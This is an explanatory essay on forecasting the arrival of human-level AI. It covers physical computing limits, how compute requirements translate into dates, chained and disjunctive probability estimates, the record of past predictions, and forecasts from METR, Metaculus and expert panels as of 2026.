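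To reach the physical limit on computing speed, Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would then resemble a nuclear explosion at several hundred million degrees, and its builders would need complete control over this plasma. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's total output.

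Lloyd also gives a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter in which most atomic nuclei each store a bit and switch 10¹⁵ times a second. Such a computer would avoid the explosion, but getting data in and out would still be a problem. A computer with 10²³ bits would take thousands of years to read its memory through one channel carrying 10¹² bits a second.

Even the theoretical limits may change. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives stricter limits from gravity's effect on the precision of clocks. They reduce the ultimate laptop's limit a thousandfold for parallel work and a billionfold for sequential work, but they reduce the limit for ordinary matter only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹.

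### Delay, heat and storage in very large minds

Sandberg worked out what such limits mean for three imaginary machines.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Diamond-like ball, 9,000 km in radius | Swarm around a star like the Sun | Ball of quark matter, 100 km in radius |
| Operations per second | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁵¹ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Storage, bits | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵² | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
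| Typical signal delay | 0.03 seconds | 11 minutes | 0.0003 seconds |

Zeus is close to the largest solid ball that could support its own weight, since diamond would collapse under the pressure at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres. Its connections take up about 2,200 times as much space as its processors, which form a layer only 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface. Each processor switches in about a trillionth of a second, but a signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, so the machine as a whole could act only a few dozen times a second.

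Heat limits Zeus even more severely. Sandberg's design keeps it at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where it can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, roughly what the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. By Landauer's principle, that allows 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second, or one for about every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Almost every operation must therefore be reversible, meaning that the machine keeps enough information to undo it. In practice, the machine must still erase some information, because correcting errors and dealing with an unpredictable outside world both require it.

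Uranos can erase far more information because it has a star's energy and a huge surface to cool it, but its size causes delays of minutes. Chronos is faster and more compact, but it depends on exotic physics. A non-rotating ball of its mass would be a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent the collapse, and it isn't known whether quark matter can store information.

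A less exotic example appears in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on the same problem. If a solid ball cools only by radiating heat from its surface, its largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P,

where T is the highest temperature it can survive, P is the heat it produces per cubic metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A brain produces about 14,300 watts per cubic metre. Material that produced this much heat and melted at 3,600 kelvin could form a ball up to 2 kilometres in radius. With processors that produce 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the limit is 29 centimetres. Pumping coolant through the ball allows a larger one, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the connections.

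Slowing the machine down helps more. In one design from the post, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine performs far more operations in total, but each part runs more slowly.

These limits are far beyond any that constrain people now. The 2-kilometre ball would have the volume of about 24 trillion brains and use over twenty times as much power as humanity. Builders would run short of energy and money long before the ball reached the radius at which it melts.

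### Why the limits don't give a date

No known physical law stops computers from going far beyond the brain's computing power, even if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s. But this doesn't show that anybody can build such computers, or how long it would take. Lloyd warns that computers may never reach his physical limits, and Sandberg says it is unknown whether people could build his machines. Sandberg also leaves out the limits of software, which he thinks may be harder to overcome than the physical ones.

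Going from Colossus 2 to 10⁴² operations per second takes 69 doublings, which would take 40 years at seven months per doubling or nearly 140 years at two years per doubling. Both calculations assume that a trend in data centers continues until it needs a large share of a star's output. Bradbury thought growth in silicon production could provide enough processors to surround a star by 2250, but they would use up most of the silicon in Venus. Bostrom avoided the question of timing because his argument about simulations works equally well if the technology takes hundreds of thousands of years.

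In a 2000 paper, Lloyd calculated that two more decades of exponential progress would produce computers that process information at the scale of single atoms. Physicists had already stored bits on individual atoms in small experiments, so this was physically possible. In 2026, ordinary chips still use many thousands of atoms for each bit.

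## Turning the requirements into a probability for each date

A forecaster has to combine the separate estimates of the hardware, software and I/O requirements. All three are uncertain, so the result should be a probability for each year instead of a single date.

### What an order of magnitude costs in years

If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, every extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by

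1 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

The table applies this to a gap of three orders of magnitude, like the one between Bostrom's 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and to a gap of fifteen, like the one between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s in the brain emulation roadmap.

| Growth in computing | Years per order of magnitude | Three orders | Fifteen orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5.0 | 15 years | 75 years |
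| 3.6 times a year | 1.8 | 5.4 years | 27 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 1.0 | 2.9 years | 15 years |

The second and third rates are Crox's figures for the largest training runs, without and with better algorithms. They apply to Cotra's anchors, whose medians run from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At 10.7 times a year, crossing those 14 orders of magnitude takes about 14 years. The rates don't apply to an emulation, because better ways to train networks don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a neuron.

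Fast growth therefore makes uncertainty about the requirement matter less, but only while the growth lasts. Part of the growth factor of 3.6 comes from companies spending more each year, and their spending can't grow faster than the economy for 27 years. If growth slows, the date for reaching the upper end of a wide range is delayed much more than the date for reaching the lower end.

Bostrom used this kind of conversion in 1998 to answer the objection that some neurons may need updates every millisecond, whereas his brain estimate assumed that a simulation updates each neuron every 10 milliseconds. He replied that the extra order of magnitude would delay his later date for the hardware by only three to five years. If several such objections were right, though, their delays would add up.

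### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a human-level machine could exist by 2031, 2041 and 2051. She starts with the hardware. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The largest data center already has about that much computing power, so she puts the chance that the hardware exists at 90%. She spreads the other 10% evenly over the next five orders of magnitude and assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. Each tenfold increase then takes about five years and adds 2 percentage points.

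The remaining inputs in the table are invented. She sets the I/O probability at 98% throughout, since her machine only has to work at a screen. At first she considers only training as a way of getting the software.

| Available by | 2031 | 2041 | 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| I/O | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Software from training | 15% | 40% | 55% |
| **All three, training only** | 14% | 38% | 54% |
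| Software from emulation | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Software from another method | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Software from any method | 18% | 47% | 68% |
| **All three, any method** | 16% | 44% | 66% |

To get the first row in bold, she multiplies the three rows above it. For 2041, this is 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 38%. The result stays close to the figure for software because the other two requirements are nearly certain.

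She then allows for other ways of getting the software. The chance that at least one method works is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail, which for 2041 is

1 − (0.60 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 47%.

With training alone, the probability of meeting all the requirements passes 50% in about 2049. Including the two unlikely alternatives moves that date five years earlier, to about 2044.

Both calculations treat the inputs as independent. If the methods tend to fail for the same reason, such as intelligence being harder to produce than anyone expects, emulation and the unknown method add less to the probability. If they can succeed only when training also does, they add nothing. She has also assumed that every method needs the same hardware, which overstates emulation's chances.

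### The Uncertain Future

In 2009 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, presented the Uncertain Future, an online calculator that did such sums with each user's own beliefs. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explain in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that they built it because well-known futurists usually described a single scenario in detail. People tend to be too confident in scenarios they can easily picture, and they neglect the large category of "everything else".

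The model had four parts, which The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists as questions:

- Is human-level AI possible in principle?
- How long will it take if no catastrophe interrupts research and nothing greatly speeds it up?
- What if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupts it?
- What if ways of boosting human brains speed it up?

Users drew a probability curve for each input, such as how long Moore's law would continue or how much computation a brain needs. The program combined the curves using a network of causes and effects that change over time. Many users found that the future they had thought most likely had less than half the total probability, because there were so many ways for at least one input to differ from what they expected.

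Users could also load ready-made curves based on published estimates. For the brain's computing power, the "Kurzweil" curve was centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the "Bostrom" curve on about 2 × 10¹⁹. At five years per order of magnitude, the two centres are 24 years apart. The Bostrom curve had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, or 15 years.

The second label was misleading because 2 × 10¹⁹ was Bostrom's figure for a simulation as detailed as Blue Brain's. A user who trusted it started at least two orders of magnitude above Bostrom's own estimate.

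Rayhawk and colleagues hoped that two people who disagreed about AI could use the calculator to find which input caused the disagreement. That is probably the best use for this kind of model. But users could change only the inputs, not how the designers had connected them, and those connections can matter just as much.

### Ten steps and a probability below 1%

In an essay for a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated the probability that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They divided this outcome into ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

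| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
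| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The multiplication is correct and no single figure in the table looks absurd, but multiplying ten moderately uncertain steps almost always gives a small product. Even at 80% each, the result is 11%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and ends up with an overall probability that is far too low.

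The rule for multiplying probabilities is sound if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. People find this difficult, as a small example shows. Suppose AI research is either easier than expected or harder, with equal chances. If it is easier, each of five steps has a 95% chance of success. If it is harder, each has a 25% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 8%. The correct answer is

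½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.25⁵ = 39%.

Every success is evidence that research is easier than expected, so it makes the next success more likely. Assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the correct probabilities for the five steps are 60%, 80%, 90%, 94% and 95%, rather than 60% for each.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and said they had adjusted for it. For example, they assumed that a world close to success would build chip factories much faster than they are built today. Christiano argued that the structure was still wrong because many of the ten events are sources of delay, not separate conditions. A war might delay AI by a few years, but an unexpectedly good algorithm could make up for the delay. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. The sum has a 50% chance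 of being above its average, but the chance that all five quantities are above theirs is only 1 in 32.

Sanders answered that the 70% for war already allowed for this, because it was the probability that no war would delay AI past 2043. Christiano replied that in that case the list should also include events that would speed AI up. Another commenter on the essay calculated the effect of three such events: an international race, an expensive early AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AI by the date when it would otherwise arrive later, the total probability rises from 0.4% to 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was "very reasonable" and gave much higher numbers.

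The 5% corrections are as much guesswork as the original figures, and the commenter conceded that a delay of decades would be hard to make up. The reply doesn't make AI by 2043 likely, but it does show that a result below 1% depends on leaving out every fortunate surprise.

The brain estimate affected the result less than one might expect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a machine needs about a million FLOP per synapse, far more than most estimates. Sanders thought that lowering this by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the third step. That would roughly double the total probability but leave it below 1%.

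*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a forecaster can make the opposite mistake with alternative routes. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 41%. If the forecaster gives each route 20%, the answer becomes 67%, and if she adds the five 20% estimates, she gets 100%. People rarely write this sum down. More often, they say that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the impression that it must be nearly certain.

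### A case for a date

Multiplying probabilities also helps explain why Bostrom said in a 2008 postscript that his "case for" superintelligence by 2033 did not mean he thought it more likely than not. The case in his original paper depended on three predictions. He called it "likely" that the hardware would exist by 2025 and "not implausible" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain by about 2012, and he expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI.

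Bostrom gave no probabilities, but if each of these had a 70% chance, the chance of all three would be 34%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing and still think the conclusion is probably false. By 2008 Bostrom also had some evidence about the weakest step, as he saw somewhat more interest in general AI than a few years earlier but no major breakthrough.

The postscript gives only an upper limit of 50%. That limit is consistent with a probability of 40% or 5%, which would justify very different amounts of preparation.

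### The record of past predictions

A forecaster could also ignore the requirements and look at how well people have predicted AI before. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of those labelled as expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. The database did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

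Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how a person had arrived at the prediction. Some people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

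| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though the numbers in each are small. Researchers who work towards human-level AI are the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

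The 15 predictions in the database that had already failed also resembled the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala suggested that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because only predictions of early dates could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970 that AI would take 60 years, for example, is not in the failed group. People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to publish a date. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counted the whole survey as one prediction.

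It can be reasonable to keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. If AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median date stays twenty years away until somebody makes the discovery.

The study's best argument for distrusting these dates, which doesn't depend on the database, is that experts make good judgements when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar tasks, and people forecasting human-level AI don't get it. Its first arrival is a one-time event, and most forecasters will have stopped forecasting before they learn whether they were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer.

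Armstrong and Sotala recommended dividing a prediction into checkable parts and separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that mainly takes time and money, such as improving chips, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. They criticised arguments of the form "Moore's law, hence AI", which treat the whole problem as grind, and cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example. The criticism is a little unfair to Bostrom, who discussed the software at length, but they were right that his dates for hardware were much better founded than his guess about neuroscience.

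They considered brain emulation one of the few routes where someone had argued convincingly that only long, routine work remained. That judgement now looks too optimistic, because researchers still cannot record all the neurons in a mammal's brain.

### How forecasters justified their dates in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 have much more evidence about AI than Bostrom had, but they still disagree by decades. Astral Codex Ten describes a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. Cotra's 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of that range.

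The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, relies on trends in what AI can do, mainly the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, as METR measures it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

A rough version of the calculation starts from a task length of 16 hours, the minimum METR gave for a system it tested in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings longer. If the length doubles every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027 and six-month tasks in early 2028. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the rate METR gave for 2019 to 2025 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028 and six-month tasks in autumn 2029.

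Here too, fast growth makes the exact requirement less important. If task length doubles every four months, a tenfold increase takes only 13 months. But a trend in well-defined software tasks may not hold for work whose results are hard to check.

The group also considers how much AI speeds up programming, because faster AI research would shorten every later step. Research as a whole would speed up less than programming does. If coding takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes the coding three times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast.

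Revenue is another of its indicators, and a helpful one because customers pay only for systems they expect to be useful. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year that tripled it annually would reach $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world economy, in under five years. To earn that much, its systems would probably have to do a large share of the world's work. But the trend might end well before then, since sales of new products often grow fast at first and then slow.

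The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of experts and superforecasters, who can each weigh the evidence in their own way. It reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

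Headlines that give only the year 2050 leave out the 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance attached to 2050 suggests roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then, so the panel would consider AGI more likely than not only by some later date.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The weaker system has to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one must pass a harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car.

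### How much definitions explain

Mostly the same kind of people forecast on the two Metaculus questions, and the stricter definition adds about four years to their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is even stricter in one important way, because it requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This creates another long chain of requirements, and the hardest occupation determines the date. The panel also has to agree that the standard has been met, which may take time. But the machine doesn't need a robot body, whereas the Metaculus system has to build a car.

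These differences probably don't account for the whole 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050. Suppose the institute's definition requires AI to handle tasks a thousand times longer than the Metaculus definition does. That is ten doublings, which would take a little over three years at the rate the AI Futures Project uses. For someone who expects that trend to continue, a stricter definition alone wouldn't move the date from 2032 to 2050. Most of the panel must expect the trend to slow down, or think it measures the wrong thing.

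Sanders's reply to critics suggests that definitions matter more for people who expect slower progress. He said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that doubled the world's economic output. Their 0.4% estimate was for machines that do nearly all work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to have humans do it.

Recent evidence somewhat favours the earlier dates. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Benchmarks can improve faster than AI's usefulness at work, so the experts' dates may be less wrong than their benchmark forecasts.

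The disagreement about trends should become easier to settle soon. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, AI systems should be completing month-long software projects about half the time by spring 2027. METR's current tests are too short to check this, so someone will have to build longer ones first.
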